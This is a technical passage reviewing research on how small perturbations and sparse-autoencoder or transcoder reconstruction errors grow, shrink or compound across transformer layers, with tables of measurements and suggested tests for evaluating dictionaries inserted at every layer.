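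Jaca and colleagues found a different pattern in both DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini. When they slightly disturbed one token's embedding, the resulting deviation grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle layers and shrank in the last layers.

They also measured the components separately. The MLPs stretched a randomly oriented deviation in all but the first few layers, and most strongly near the end. Yet the overall deviation grows fastest where the MLPs stretch least, probably because normalization magnifies a deviation while the residual stream's norm is small and shrinks it once the norm has grown.

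But normalization cannot explain why the deviation gets shorter in the last layers. At most, it stops a layer from responding to the deviation, which leaves the deviation already in the stream unchanged. To shorten it, the layers must add something that opposes it. Damping can therefore be passive, when the stream grows faster than the deviation, or active, when later layers cancel the deviation.

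In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) tested much larger displacements in Llama 3.1 8B. They laid a grid of points over the plane of the first two principal components of the model's activations and replaced the stream with each point in turn. Streams displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 moved back toward the undisturbed path more reliably than those displaced at layer 0 or 31, and ended with a lower squared error.

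The experiment's design may account for much of this difference. Each replacement vector contained the mean activation over all layers, which probably has a far larger norm than a normal stream at layer 0. A stream displaced at layer 31 of a 32-layer model has almost no layers left in which to recover. The follow-up trajectories came from a single prompt. Fernando and Guitchounts also caution that such jumps may not show how the model handles subtler changes. The result is best taken as early evidence that the middle layers can pull a badly displaced stream back, but it does not provide a usable recovery rate.

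### Growth rates per layer

Dynamical systems researchers describe sensitivity with Lyapunov exponents, the average logarithmic growth rates of small deviations over unlimited time. A transformer has only a few dozen layers, so Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, use the finite-time version:

$$\chi_i(T) = \frac{1}{T}\log s_i(T)$$

The singular value $s_i(T)$ is the factor by which $T$ layers together stretch the $i$-th of a set of perpendicular directions. An exponent of 0.1 means growth of about 10.5% per layer, and a negative exponent means shrinkage.

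In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) measured the largest exponents in two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, at checkpoints throughout training. Training made individual layers much more sensitive. In the 12-layer Pythia-160M, a perturbation in an average layer's most sensitive direction grew 1.8 times as much as the stream at initialization and 8.8 times as much at the end of training, but the exponent of the whole stack rose only from 0.45 to 0.58 per layer.

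Multiplying the largest stretch of each layer in the trained Pythia-160M gives a factor of more than $10^{13}$, but the largest stretch through all 12 layers together is only about 1,000. The product is so much larger because layers seldom pass on a deviation in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Farid found that this alignment between layers weakened during training. The values are averages over only eight prompts of 16 tokens.

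For current, larger models, the most detailed measurements come from Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*. They computed exact layer Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. To count the directions that dominate the end-to-end response, they used the effective rank of the product of these Jacobians:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

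It was 6.7 out of 4,096 dimensions for Llama, and 5.9 for Gemma. For OLMo, it fell from about 326 at random initialization to about 42 after training. The alignment between neighbouring layers was also close to chance, which agrees with Farid's result.

Llama's end-to-end effective rank of about seven shows that its sensitivity is very uneven across directions. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven directions survive, but the effective rank doesn't show that errors in the others shrink. If a model stretched one direction 1,000-fold and left the remaining 4,095 unchanged, its effective rank would be 1.06, even though no error had shrunk.

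Their eigenvalue counts need similar care. In Llama's middle layers, only 17–30% of the eigenvalues exceed one in size, which might suggest that most deviations shrink there. However, the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 10\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

has both eigenvalues at 0.5 and still stretches the vector $(0,1)$ about tenfold. Llama's layers have a lot of this off-diagonal structure, especially the early ones, so singular values or direct perturbations are a safer guide to growth.

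Some of the eigenvalue results describe the mean Jacobian over many texts. Ostrow and colleagues found that, in four open models, the singular values of the mean Jacobian can differ greatly from those of individual Jacobians. A growth rate should therefore be measured on each prompt separately and then averaged.

### The growing stream and its massive activations

The best-established form of damping is passive. An error of constant length shrinks relative to the residual stream as the stream's norm grows. *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) reported that the norm in GPT-2-XL, an older 48-layer model, rose by about 4.5% per layer, or roughly eightfold overall, which is enough to cut such an error's relative size to about an eighth.

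Activations also grow with depth in Llama 3.1 8B, and the Jacobians from the 2026 study show how this affects a layer's response. Fernando and Guitchounts divided the size of the layer's own contribution, $J$, by the size of the full step, $I+J$. This ratio fell from 0.963 in early layers to 0.518 in late ones. If the layer's contribution is unrelated to the identity part, its response to a random deviation would fall from about 3.6 times the deviation's length to 0.6 times, and the total gain per layer would fall from about 3.7 to 1.2. The high early gain matches the fast early growth that Jaca and colleagues saw in other models. By the late layers, the residual connection carries most of the deviation.

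Massive activations, usually at the first token, are an extreme case of the same effect. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks write the extreme values, the residual connection carries them through the middle blocks, and one or a few late blocks cancel them by writing the opposite values. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 attention and MLP blocks, block 4 writes the values and block 62 cancels them.

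In between, normalization divides everything at that token by a huge number. Gradients are evidence of how strong this damping is, because the backward pass uses the transpose of the same Jacobian and so contains the same division. McClendon and colleagues removed the large entries one at a time and found that the gradient changed in inverse proportion to the token's overall size. Removing the largest entry changed that size by only about 5%, so no single entry was responsible for the damping. In fully trained Pythia models, a few entries are far larger than the rest, and a single one may matter more.

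This protection ends when the late blocks cancel the large values. Suppose the ordinary entries at the first token have a combined length of 100, the massive ones have a length of 2,000, and the error has a length of 20. The relative error is about 1% in the middle layers and 20% after the cancellation. If a dictionary replaces the cancelling block and its output is 5% too small, it leaves an extra error of length 100, as large as the ordinary entries combined. The damage may be limited in practice, since few layers remain and other tokens can only pick up the error through attention. Researchers should still plot the first token separately.

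### Flat regions around real activations

Active damping appears most clearly in experiments that move a real activation a long way. In an *Interim research report* from 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2's output changed less than expected when they disturbed a real activation. They called the region around it an activation plateau. Their motivation was superposition, the idea that models store more features than they have dimensions. Such features overlap slightly and interfere, so a model that computes with them would need to suppress small errors.

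*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) measured how changes to the residual stream after the first layer affect the final residual stream in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, they moved the first-layer activation from one prompt's value to the other's in 50 steps. The final stream changed little at first, then jumped, then levelled off. The jump was sharper in larger models and later in training, while in randomly initialized models the change was close to linear.

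Moving the same distance can therefore have very different effects, depending on whether the path crosses a boundary. Between similar prompts, such as two that end in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the smaller Qwen2 model responded almost linearly. Flat regions are compatible with Luick's linear range because the response can grow in proportion to a small disturbance, with a shallow slope that becomes steep further out.

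In *Activation Plateaus* (2025), Shinkle and Heimersheim studied where the effect arises and found that it is stronger when more layers separate the disturbance from the measurement. When Janiak and colleagues applied the disturbance after layer 7 instead of layer 1, the jump was still there but smoother.

If flat regions exist to suppress interference, a model should suppress meaningless mixtures more than real features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in six open models. For pairs of directions, they measured how far they had to rotate an activation toward each direction, and toward mixtures of the two, before the downstream change crossed a threshold. They summarized the result with an exponent $p$, which is 2 when mixtures are as effective as the pure directions and higher when the pure directions are more effective.

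In Gemma-2-9B, the mean exponent was 2.42 for directions from matched prompts and 2.28 for SAE features. Random directions averaged 2.03, and controls matched to the data's covariance averaged 2.05. The difference is consistent but small in practice. At $p = 2.3$, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs to be only about 5% larger than a pure one to cross the threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true advantage is larger, because their candidates only approximate the model's real features. They also accept that flat regions might have another cause, such as a general tendency to return activations to the region where real ones lie.

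A replacement model may not benefit from this damping. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* built artificial activations from SAE features, much as a decoder does, and found weaker plateaus around them than around real ones. Tests that disturb real activations may therefore overestimate how well a replacement model tolerates further errors.

### Later components that compensate for missing ones

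Removing a component's output is another large disturbance, and later components sometimes compensate for part of the loss. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called this the Hydra effect after removing attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model while it recalled facts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the correct answer, and late MLPs that normally reduce the score of the most likely token reduced it less. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, so it had not been trained with parts missing.

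In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the result by removing single attention heads from models of several families on ordinary text. The models commonly compensated for the removal, but incompletely, and the amount varied so much between prompts that they sometimes overcompensated. One cause was the final normalization, which scales up the rest of the residual stream when removing a head's output reduces the stream's norm. Another was a small set of neurons that suppressed the affected token less than usual.

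Both studies used models that are now outdated, and they measured the scores of particular tokens, not the length of a deviation. Their repair rates also don't apply to dictionary errors, which rarely amount to removing a whole head. The cancellation that Chen and colleagues found in Qwen3-32B is closer to the present problem because it occurred with small errors spread over every layer.

### Where the measurements disagree

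The results conflict most clearly in the last layers, where deviations shrank in Jaca and colleagues' two models but grew sharply in Luick's experiment on Gemma-2-2B. Perturbation size cannot explain the conflict, because both experiments stayed within the linear range. Token position and the quantity measured may explain part of it, since Luick recorded the response at a different token from the perturbed one and saw no matching jump in the residual stream's direction. Both studies found that the late MLPs stretch deviations strongly. The rest of the conflict may reflect a real difference between model families, and settling that would require applying the same perturbation to all of them.

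*Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) reports nearly the reverse of Jaca and colleagues' profile, with shallow layers shrinking disturbances and deep layers amplifying them. A plausible reason is that the two studies disturbed the stream in different directions. In one of the paper's examples, the disturbance changed a single entry of the stream by 0.01 or by 1%, for the input "Cats are animals". Single entries are unusual directions because massive activations also occur in them. One short sentence is also weak evidence for a general pattern.

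The evidence for flat regions in Gemma is also mixed. Janiak and colleagues name Gemma as a notable exception to their results, while Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B. The methods may explain the difference, since the first study moved between two real activations and the second rotated toward chosen directions. The studies may also have used different versions of Gemma.

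Training also seems to have opposite effects in the two models, making Pythia's layers more sensitive but flattening OLMo's response to small displacements. The results probably differ because the studies tested different directions. Farid tracked the direction that each layer stretches most, while Janiak and colleagues moved activations toward those of other prompts. Both results can hold if training concentrates sensitivity in a few directions, as the fall in OLMo's effective rank suggests.

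The direction of a dictionary's errors therefore matters a great deal. A random error in Llama 3.1 8B would have about 4% of its length within a given set of seven directions. If those seven directions dominate the response, an error of the same size with 40% of its length there would end up about ten times as long as the random one.

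## Measuring what one dictionary leaves out at one layer

Because the direction of an error matters so much, a researcher who plans to use dictionaries at several layers should first test each one alone, measuring both the size of its error and how that error affects the output.

### Why the size of an error does not settle the harm

For a small error $e$ in an activation, the KL divergence at the output is roughly $\tfrac12 e^{\top}He$. The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the divergence with respect to the activation, so it is large in the directions to which the output is sensitive. If $H$ is about the same for every token, the average harm is

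$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}] \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(HC), \qquad C = \mathbb{E}[e\,e^{\top}]$$

The error enters the FVU only through $\mathrm{tr}(C)$, its mean squared length. The harm also depends on whether the error lies in sensitive directions.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that an activation's direction matters more, relative to its length, in later layers. At layer 9, giving one token's activation a random new direction while keeping its length fixed changed the output 2.2 times as much as rescaling it to between half and five times its length. The ratio rose to 3.5 at layer 18 and 11.6 at layer 27. Yet a random new direction moves the activation by only about 1.4 times its length, while the largest rescaling moves it by four times its length.

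A direction's variance can also be a poor measure of how much it matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, describes a 2024 experiment in which the highest-variance direction at one site had no effect on the model's behavior after the first token. A dictionary trained only to reconstruct activations used 593 features to represent that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two.

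The survey also describes the reverse case, in which a small share of the variance had a large effect. Researchers split the vectors that represent concepts into two parts. One part, built from directions that strongly affect which words the model will produce, held only 6–7% of the variance. When they replaced this part with the matching part of another concept's vector, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the other part. The models were proprietary and the survey found no replication, but if the result is typical, a dictionary with an FVU of 7% could miss most of what matters for a task.

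Actual dictionaries show the same mismatch. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the part of an activation that could not be predicted from an earlier layer, then added the predicted part back. On Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained 78–86% of the variance, compared with 82–90% for ordinary SAEs. But when each dictionary received the original model's activations, they raised the model's loss less than ordinary SAEs did at every sparsity level.

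### Comparing the error with random changes of equal size

A simple test separates the effect of an error's direction from that of its size. For each token, record the length of the reconstruction error, $\varepsilon = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert$. Run the model once with the reconstruction $\hat x$ in place of $x$, and again with $x+\varepsilon u$, where $u$ is a random direction of length one. Then compare the two changes in the output:

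$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q_{\hat x})}{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q_{x+\varepsilon u})}$$

A ratio above one means the dictionary's errors do more harm than random errors of the same length. For small errors, KL divergence grows with the square of the error's length, so at $\rho = 4$ a random error would have to be about twice as long to do as much harm.

In 2024, Wes Gurnee ran this test on residual-stream SAEs for GPT-2 Small, drawing $u$ uniformly from all directions. The ratio ranged from about 2.2 to 4.5, depending on the layer. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation at just one token, so errors reinforcing one another across tokens could not explain it. Gurnee called the errors pathological because they suggested that SAEs systematically lose something the model needs.

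An error can produce such a ratio by lying modestly more in sensitive directions than a random error does. Suppose KL is 100 times as sensitive to error in 1% of the dimensions as to error in the rest. A uniformly random error has 1% of its squared length in those dimensions. An error of the same length with 4% in them increases KL about 2.5 times as much.

A uniformly random vector may be too mild a comparison because it lacks the covariance of real activations. For a closer match, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) uses the difference between two activations unrelated to the one being tested as the random direction. These two activations are either real or drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

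Some earlier experiments had instead moved an activation toward another one. That also subtracts part of the original activation, which Lee and Heimersheim found especially damaging. Reconstruction errors don't necessarily subtract part of the original, so comparing them with these moves would have made the errors look less harmful than they are.

Gurnee's gap reappeared with uniformly random directions but mostly closed with the matched directions. At layer 6, the reconstruction and the matched random changes had nearly the same effect across SAEs of different sparsity. At other layers, the agreement varied considerably.

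Gurnee's measurement still holds, but the idea that SAE errors are unusually harmful has lost most of its support. The errors seem to do about as much damage as a perturbation of the same length that follows the ordinary variation between activations. That is still a lot of damage, and estimating it with uniformly random noise gives too low a figure. The evidence is narrow, because both studies used GPT-2 Small and the comparison relies on averages. When Lee and Heimersheim looked at individual cases, the difference between directions matched to ordinary variation and uniformly random ones was less clear-cut.

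The length of the error also affects the comparison. Lee and Heimersheim varied the length of the errors from SAEs trained to preserve the model's output. The output changed little up to a length of about 50, then changed sharply. For scale, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. Testing only the original length would miss this threshold, which matters if other dictionaries will add to the error.

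### How much of the error is predictable

Dictionary errors also have a structure that random noise lacks. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used linear regressions to predict the errors of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 from the activations. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 tokens and tested them on another 97,000. The regressions explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length and 15–72% of the variance in the error vector.

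Shrinkage could explain part of this, since the Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the true activations. But if shrinkage were the only cause, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, and their cosine similarity was only around 0.5. The SAEs were therefore also missing other directions.

Engels and colleagues split each error into the part that the regression predicts, which they call linear error, and the remainder, which they call nonlinear error. Restoring either part reduced the model's loss roughly in proportion to the part's size, so both contribute to the loss. The linear part shrinks as dictionaries get larger, but in the middle layers the nonlinear part stayed about constant when the number of active features per token was fixed.

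Larger dictionaries may therefore give diminishing returns. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the fit that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* quotes is

$$\mathrm{FVU} = 0.186 + 2.708\,m^{-0.317}$$

where $m$ is the number of features. Going from 16,000 features to a million would cut the FVU from about 31% to 22%, and no dictionary of this kind would get below 18.6%. That floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes tested, and other training methods might lower it.

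The split also depends on the text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma-2-9B on clinical text only, and their errors were smaller and less linearly predictable than those of general-purpose SAEs. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives limits on how closely patterns in an optimal dictionary's error can resemble its learned features. SAEs trained on web text exceeded these limits on code, most clearly for features that respond to whitespace. The error measured on general web text may therefore be a poor guide to the error in a trace of a programming prompt.

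### Why errors at successive layers are related

Predictability makes it unsafe to treat the errors from different layers as independent. Write the error at layer $l$ as a linear part plus a remainder, $e_l = B_l x_l + n_l$, leaving out constants. Poduval and colleagues found that a linear map plus a constant predicts a large fraction of the variance in a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's, so $x_{l+1} \approx A_l x_l$. Then

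$$e_l = B_l\,x_l + n_l, \qquad e_{l+1} \approx B_{l+1}A_l\,x_l + n_{l+1}$$

Both errors depend on the same activation $x_l$. If the two dictionaries miss similar directions, their errors on a given token will tend to point the same way.

Suppose that half of each error is linear, that these halves point in the same direction at every layer, and that the remainders are unrelated. Any two errors then have a cosine similarity of 0.5. In the earlier example of 24 layers with errors of 0.05 each and a gain of one, the total error would be 0.87 instead of 0.245. This is pessimistic, because in Gemma-2-9B the linear maps predict less as the layers get further apart, and the linear parts could also point in different directions or cancel.

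Direct evidence for the link is weaker than this argument might suggest. Engels and colleagues could explain at most about 10% of the SAE error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B using the SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into that layer. However, each reconstruction leaves out whatever its own SAE missed, so this result doesn't measure how similar the layer 20 error is to the errors of the components' SAEs.

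Errors also cluster on particular tokens. Large SAEs had large errors on mostly the same tokens as small ones, and Gurnee found that tokens with unusually harmful errors at one layer tended to have them at other layers. The total error on those tokens can be far higher than one would estimate from per-layer averages.

These results come from SAEs on the residual stream. Transcoders approximate MLP outputs, and their errors add up in the stream, so the cosine between errors at different layers matters even more for them. It needs to be measured in the model under study.

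### How a few huge entries distort the scores

Massive activations can make even the size of the error misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the middle layers of ten language models. They found that a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), held 70–99.9% of the activations' variance. If $w_1$ is that share, the FVU splits exactly into two parts:

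$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

"Content" here means everything outside PC1. SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the content FVU is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported FVU. For Qwen-2.5-7B, that factor is about 890.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Loss increase (nats) |
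|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

The Gemma dictionary's total FVU is 180 times the Qwen dictionary's, yet it raises the loss less. Content FVU is a more sensible basis for comparison, though it still measures variance. The Pythia dictionary has a lower content FVU than the Qwen one but raises the loss twice as much, possibly because the two models differ in their sensitivity to error.

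The same distortion affects comparisons between layers of one model. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds about 94% of the variance at layer 12 but only 11% at the last layer. If the content FVU were 20% at both layers and PC1 were reconstructed perfectly, the reported FVU would be 1.2% at layer 12 and 17.8% at the last layer. Someone looking for the weakest dictionary would pick the last layer's, even though both reconstruct the content equally well.

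Published scores obscure this to different degrees. Delisle and Tan found that content FVU was typically about twice the total FVU for Gemma Scope 2, and about 99 times the total for a set of Qwen dictionaries. The Qwen developers had dropped activations of extreme length in training, and when Delisle and Tan also removed about the most extreme 0.8% from the evaluation, the ratio fell to about 1.03. Leaving out only the first token isn't always enough, since doing so cut PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

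PC1 also affects what the dictionary learns. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active features were partly aligned with PC1, leaving almost none to represent the content. Delisle and Tan removed PC1 before training and added it back to the reconstruction, which reduced the loss increase by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.6–11% in the other models they tested.

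Choosing features by how much the loss rises without them causes a related problem. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features by this measure had no match in a second dictionary trained from a different random start. Many of them jointly rebuild PC1 while their other components cancel, so removing one leaves the rest no longer cancelling. Excluding features with a squared cosine to PC1 of 0.01 or more fixed most of the problem without retraining.

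### What to record for each layer

Before inserting several dictionaries together, record the following for each one, using the kind of text that the trace will cover:

- Total FVU, content FVU and PC1's share of the variance, with the first token reported separately and any token filtering stated.
- The loss increase and KL divergence when this dictionary alone is in the model, including the worst tokens as well as the average.
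- The KL divergence from matched random changes of the same length, token by token, and again at two and four times that length.
- The average error vector, and the share of the remaining error that a linear regression on the dictionary's input can predict for held-out tokens.
- The cosine similarity between this layer's error and those of the other layers on the same tokens, all measured on the original model's activations.

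## Inserting dictionaries at every layer at once

Researchers need to test the whole stack of dictionaries as well as each one alone. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction from replacement. Reconstruction is how closely a transcoder's output matches the true MLP output, usually measured by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Replacement is how closely the whole model, with every transcoder in place, matches the original model, measured by KL divergence or top-token agreement. The paper shows that better reconstruction does not always come with better replacement.

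### Three protocols

Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish three ways to run the dictionaries, which differ in how many MLPs they replace and which stream the encoders read.

| Protocol | MLPs replaced | Stream the encoders read | What the loss increase includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer | One at a time | Original | One new error and the original layers' response to it |
| Clean-input | All | Original, saved from a separate run | Every layer's new error, but no dictionary's response to earlier errors |
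| Error-propagating | All | Altered | Every layer's new error and every dictionary's response to earlier errors |

The clean-input protocol requires running the original model as well as the replacement model. A researcher saves the original model's residual stream at every layer and feeds those saved vectors to the encoders, while the dictionaries' outputs replace the MLP outputs. Errors still add up in the altered stream, but they don't enter any dictionary's input. The replacement model runs on its own only under the error-propagating protocol, which Ameisen and colleagues use to test their replacement model.

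The difference between the clean-input and error-propagating losses shows how the dictionaries respond to errors from earlier layers. It can be positive or negative. In the quantized Qwen3-32B, later layers cancelled part of the error from earlier layers, and a dictionary can reproduce that only if its input includes the error.

### Results from a four-layer model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the protocols to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, whose loss on ordinary text was 2.71 nats. They trained transcoders with an average of 8, 16 or 32 active features per layer. Most transcoders learn to reproduce each MLP's output, but these learned to preserve the whole model's predictions, as measured by KL divergence. The researchers trained a separate set under each protocol and then tested every set under all three. The main results for per-layer transcoders were:

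| Training | Test | Loss increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer | Single-layer, averaged over layers | 0.13–0.19 |
| Single-layer | All four together | 0.56–0.99 |
| Clean-input | Clean-input | 0.18 at best |
| Clean-input | Error-propagating | 2.9–3.5 |
| Error-propagating | Error-propagating | 0.32 at best |
| Error-propagating | Clean-input | 1.6–2.2 |

Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. For scale, the model's loss was 0.13 nats above its final value after 27% of its training compute, and 0.31 nats above it after 8%. Inserting even the best single transcoder therefore raises the loss by about as much as the last 73% of training compute lowered it. A loss increase of 2.9–3.5 nats makes the correct next token 18 to 33 times less probable, in the geometric mean.

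### Do the losses add up?

If the increases in loss from the four single-layer transcoders added up, replacing all four MLPs would raise the loss by four times the average increase, or 0.52 to 0.76 nats. The measured increase was 0.56 to 0.99 nats, so the joint effect is roughly additive or somewhat worse.

This gives a rough idea of how the errors are aligned. Suppose the loss grows with the square of the total error, each of $L$ layers alone costs $a$, and the errors have an average cosine similarity $c$ when weighted by the output's sensitivity. The joint loss is then

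$$L\,a\,\big(1+(L-1)\,c\big)$$

If the errors at the four layers were fully aligned, the loss would rise by 16 times $a$, or 2.1 to 3.0 nats. The measured losses imply a cosine between about 0.03 and 0.10, so the errors were nearly unrelated. This estimate is crude, because losses this large are probably outside the range where the quadratic rule holds. It also assumes that the low ends of the two ranges go together, as do the high ends.

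Four layers are too few to show how much slight alignment between the layers' errors raises the loss in a deep model. At a cosine of 0.1, the joint loss is 1.3 times the sum of the single-layer losses for four layers, but 4.5 times the sum for 36. Even without alignment, 36 dictionaries that each add 0.1 nats of loss would together add 3.6 nats.

A researcher can test whether errors compound by inserting dictionaries at more and more layers and plotting the increase in loss against the number of dictionaries. If each dictionary alone raises the loss by a similar amount, a straight line means that the increases add, while an upward curve means that the errors are aligned or that later layers amplify them. The curve must eventually flatten, because further errors do little additional damage once the model has lost most of its ability.

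### Dictionaries that compensate for one another

The large losses in the mismatched tests need a different explanation, and the toy model shows one way they can arise. Its stream should be 2 after layer 1 and 4 after layer 2. If the first dictionary leaves it at 1.9 instead, an exact copy of layer 2 brings it to only 3.71.

Training on the output rewards a second dictionary that adds 2.1 instead, which brings the stream to exactly 4. If this dictionary has the same slope as the true layer, it adds about 2.3 when its input is the correct value of 2. Under the clean-input protocol, where the first dictionary's shortfall is still in the stream, the total is about 4.2. Restoring the original layer 1 makes the total about 4.3, so the output is less accurate than with both dictionaries in place.

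Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained with propagating errors similarly learn both the MLP's computation and a correction for the systematic errors of earlier transcoders. When the encoders read clean streams, their inputs lack those errors, so the corrections no longer fit.

The failure in the other direction probably comes mostly from the joint training, which optimizes the four transcoders only for their combined effect on the output. They can write vectors that offset one another when every encoder reads the original stream, even if the stream between them is far from the original. Unfamiliar inputs can't account for most of the damage. The transcoders trained one layer at a time had also been trained on clean inputs and had never read an altered stream, yet running all four of those together did at most 0.99 nats of damage, compared with 2.9–3.5 for the jointly trained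 ones.

A low loss under the training protocol thus doesn't show that each dictionary computes what its MLP computes. Some features in a trace may exist mainly to correct another dictionary's errors and have no counterpart in the original model. Bushnaq and colleagues also tested a decomposition of the model's own weights, which raised the loss by 0.32–0.42 nats under all three protocols. It did worse than the best matched transcoders, but its performance didn't depend on what the encoders read.

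Conventional transcoders are less likely to learn to compensate, because each is trained to match its layer's true MLP output on the original stream. The mismatched results are therefore a reason for caution mainly about dictionaries trained together on the model's output.

Researchers can test whether dictionaries compensate for one another's errors by starting with every dictionary in place and restoring the original layers a few at a time. If each dictionary imitates its own layer, each restoration should bring the output closer to the original model's. If the output gets worse, the remaining dictionaries were compensating for errors that the restoration removed.

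*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) used this test on sparse adapters trained to imitate the MLPs of a reasoning model. Replacing only some of the layers always gave a lower KL divergence than replacing all of them, and the divergence fell steadily as more original layers were restored. When the adapters were trained without one term of the loss, called the bridging loss, their hidden states still matched the target's closely, but partial replacement raised the KL divergence substantially, which the hidden-state error alone would not have revealed.

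### Whole-model results in larger networks

Researchers have also inserted dictionaries throughout several larger networks.

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all 17 MLPs in an 18-layer language model (the first layer has none) with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). With their largest CLT, the model's top next-token prediction matched the original's 50% of the time in a test that left out easy tokens. Agreement improved as they increased the total number of features from 300,000 to 10 million, and it was higher for CLTs than for per-layer transcoders. They considered the remaining gap significant and pointed to errors compounding across layers.

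*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher agreement for Qwen3 models with 28 to 40 layers. The paper studies how a language-model agent extracts facts from a conversation, updates its stored memories and answers questions from them. With per-layer transcoders, the replacement models matched the original models' top token on 98.7% of prompts for the 0.6B and 14B models and 97.3% for the 4B and 8B models. The mean KL divergence was below 0.003.

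These percentages come from 150 prompts, 50 for each of the three tasks, tested at a single position. They correspond to 148 and 146 prompts, so the models differ by only two. The next token at that position was often highly constrained. When updating memories, for example, the model had to choose between ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NONE.

The KL divergence for the 0.6B model was 0.0004, about the same as changing a 50:50 choice to 51.4:48.6. That is remarkably low for 28 transcoders in sequence. It could be this low because the model's predictions were very confident or because the measurement included error terms. Mao and colleagues trace circuits in a local replacement model, which adds each layer's error back so that its output matches the original model's by design. They don't say whether they left those terms out when measuring agreement.

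The answer matters because they cite the 98.7% agreement to rule out poor transcoders as the reason they found no circuits for extracting facts or answering questions in the 0.6B model. If the error terms were present, that agreement would not be evidence of the transcoders' quality.

*DifFRACT* is clearer on this point because it ran its test without error terms. It replaced the MLPs in the first 16 blocks of the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] with transcoders. Each of these blocks has separate MLPs for image and text, so this took 32 transcoders. The generator turns noise into an image in four steps and runs the whole network at each step, so errors pass through the transcoders four times.

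On 512 prompts, the final latent (the compressed representation that the generator decodes into an image) had an average cosine similarity of 0.784 to the original latent. At that cosine, the altered latent misses about 39% of the original's squared length, even after the best possible rescaling. The images still kept their overall composition and object placement, and differed mainly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. *DifFRACT* concludes that the transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis. This seems reasonable for circuits that determine which objects appear and where, but less so for circuits that produce fine detail.

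**Vision transformers.** In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence on which layers matter. They trained CLTs on clean streams from CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing its embedding with embeddings of the class names. They then replaced the last few MLPs, followed by progressively earlier ones, and let the errors propagate. The table gives the classification accuracy of one 12-layer version on three image datasets.

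| MLPs replaced | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65% | 43.12% | 80.42% |
| Last 2 | 61.20% | 43.10% | 80.58% |
| Last 5 | 62.08% | 43.10% | 80.44% |
| Last 9 | 54.84% | 41.34% | 75.36% |
| All 12 | 51.12% | 39.12% | 68.90% |

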